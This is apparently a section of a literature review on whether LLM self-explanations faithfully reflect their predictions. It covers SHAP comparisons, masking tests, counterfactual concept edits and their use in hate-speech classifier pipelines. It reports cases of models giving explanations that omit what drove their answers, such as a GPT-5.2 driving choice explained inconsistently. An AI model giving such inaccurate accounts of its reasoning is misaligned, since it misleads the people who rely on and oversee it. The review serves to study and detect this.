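*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' descriptions of their own predictions with SHAP values. Four open models predicted company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences from tabular data. The researchers also asked each model whether a feature, such as profit relative to assets, would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. They determined the direction of impact under SHAP from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values over 250 rows.

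Average agreement was higher when the models also had to explain their choice: 57% rather than 50% for Gemma 2, 47% rather than 46% for Llama 3.2, 37% rather than 29% for Mistral, and 29% rather than 25% for Qwen 2.5. Random guessing among three options would give 33%.

These results are weak evidence about explanations of individual predictions. The models received a feature's name but no particular case, so they may have answered from general knowledge of finance. The question is also ambiguous for bankruptcy, where a "positive" impact could mean good for the company or a higher chance of bankruptcy. The models also predicted poorly, with an average area under the ROC curve between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

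### How low accuracy distorts the tests

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, had already shown why poor predictions are a problem for faithfulness tests. They asked LLMs to name the input words that mattered most, masked those words and counted how often the predicted label flipped. On e-SNLI, the three open models were right only 31% to 38% of the time before fine-tuning. Mistral and Llama 2 nearly always gave the same answer, so masking every word of the input flipped none of their labels, and even a perfect rationale would have scored zero.

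Fine-tuning on the task made the test informative. The table shows how often the label flipped on e-SNLI after fine-tuning. "Input × gradient" is an attribution method that multiplies each word's vector by the output's sensitivity to that vector.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the LLM | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
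| Highest input × gradient | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Highlighted by humans | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

On one dataset, the words named by two of the three LLMs mattered less than random words, partly because the LLMs didn't always follow instructions and sometimes gave too few words or words that weren't in the input. On the other two datasets, the named words mattered more than random ones but less than those selected by input × gradient.

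The warning applies only partly to *SAE-Audit*. The two LLMs were barely better than chance at predicting completion, with balanced accuracies of 61% and 63%, but their probabilities changed when Shen deleted text. The tests could therefore detect some influence from the text, though the LLMs may have had few good reasons to report.

### Evidence in favour of self-explanations

Newer LLMs do better on a different test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how an LLM would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. For 18 LLMs, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Explanations from another LLM that had given the same answer helped less, even when that LLM was stronger, which suggests that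 self-explanations contain some information about how the LLM decides.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

Unfaithful explanations may also be more common when the model's answer is wrong. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests LLMs on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and reports that Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful when its prediction was correct. Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly removed this gap, and ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 showed almost none.

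### What carries over to a classifier pipeline

In all these experiments, an LLM explains its own prediction, so the results apply fairly directly to ARG and TAPE, whose LLMs give both a verdict and reasons for it. If the reasons omit what led to the verdict, a classifier that follows them has the same omission.

Other pipelines tell the LLM the correct label. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, has Gemini 2.5 Flash justify the correct label without stating it. The LLM makes no decision of its own, so the only question is whether the text supports its rationale. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that rationales written with and without the correct label were about 92% similar in meaning. But the comparison covers only cases where the LLM would have chosen the correct label without being told, and two rationales about the same image are likely to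 be similar anyway.

SHIELD is less similar to the experiments because it asks GPT-3.5 only to extract hateful words and reasons. The deletion figures don't apply to it, since there is usually no LLM prediction to measure. GPT-3.5 can still invent quotations, but a text search can catch them. Its judgement that a word is derogatory could also depend on the writer's dialect or the group mentioned, even if the output lists only the word.

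### Editing the text and regenerating the rationale

Luo and colleagues, following Matton, compare how much each concept in a question affects an LLM's answer with how often the explanation credits it. A developer can adapt this to a pipeline by measuring the classifier's output instead. Let R(x) be a rationale generated from text x, and let x_c be the same text with concept c changed. For a fused classifier f,

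effect(c) = | average f(x, R(x_c)) − average f(x, R(x)) |

credit(c) = share of the rationales R(x) that mention c

The averages are over repeated LLM runs. The classifier reads the original x both times, so only the rationale can change its prediction. In a rationale-only design, f does not take x as an input. A large effect that gets little credit indicates a hidden influence, and frequent credit for something that has almost no effect suggests an unsound reason.

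In an invented example, an LLM reads a post about football, "The lads were animals out there today", and a version of it in another dialect. It lists "animals" as derogatory in 20 of 100 runs for the first version and 70 of 100 for the second. If the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.8 when the word is listed and 0.1 when it isn't, the average probability rises from 0.24 to 0.59. Dialect accounts for this increase of 0.35 but gets zero credit in the explanation, even though every listed word is in the post and the classifier follows the rationale. A single run of each version could easily miss the effect, which is one reason *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating single runs as definitive.

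Tests that insert words into the text are easier to automate. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) checks whether an inserted word that changes the prediction appears in the new explanation. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses an LLM to add a random adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. But *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that searching for the inserted word misses synonyms and accepts illogical explanations that contain it, so someone still has to read a sample of the rationales.

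A developer can also try to remove hidden influences. Luo and colleagues have a second LLM delete everything from the question that the first LLM's explanation didn't credit, then ask the first LLM again. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation between how much the input affected the answer and how much credit the explanation gave it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4. Much of this gain results from the method itself, because a deleted hint can't affect the answer.

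In a fused pipeline, the classifier would also have to read the shortened post, because it could still get the deleted details directly from the full one. The method also works poorly with SHIELD's one-sided prompt. If the LLM lists only "animals" from the football post, deleting the rest removes the context that made the word harmless.
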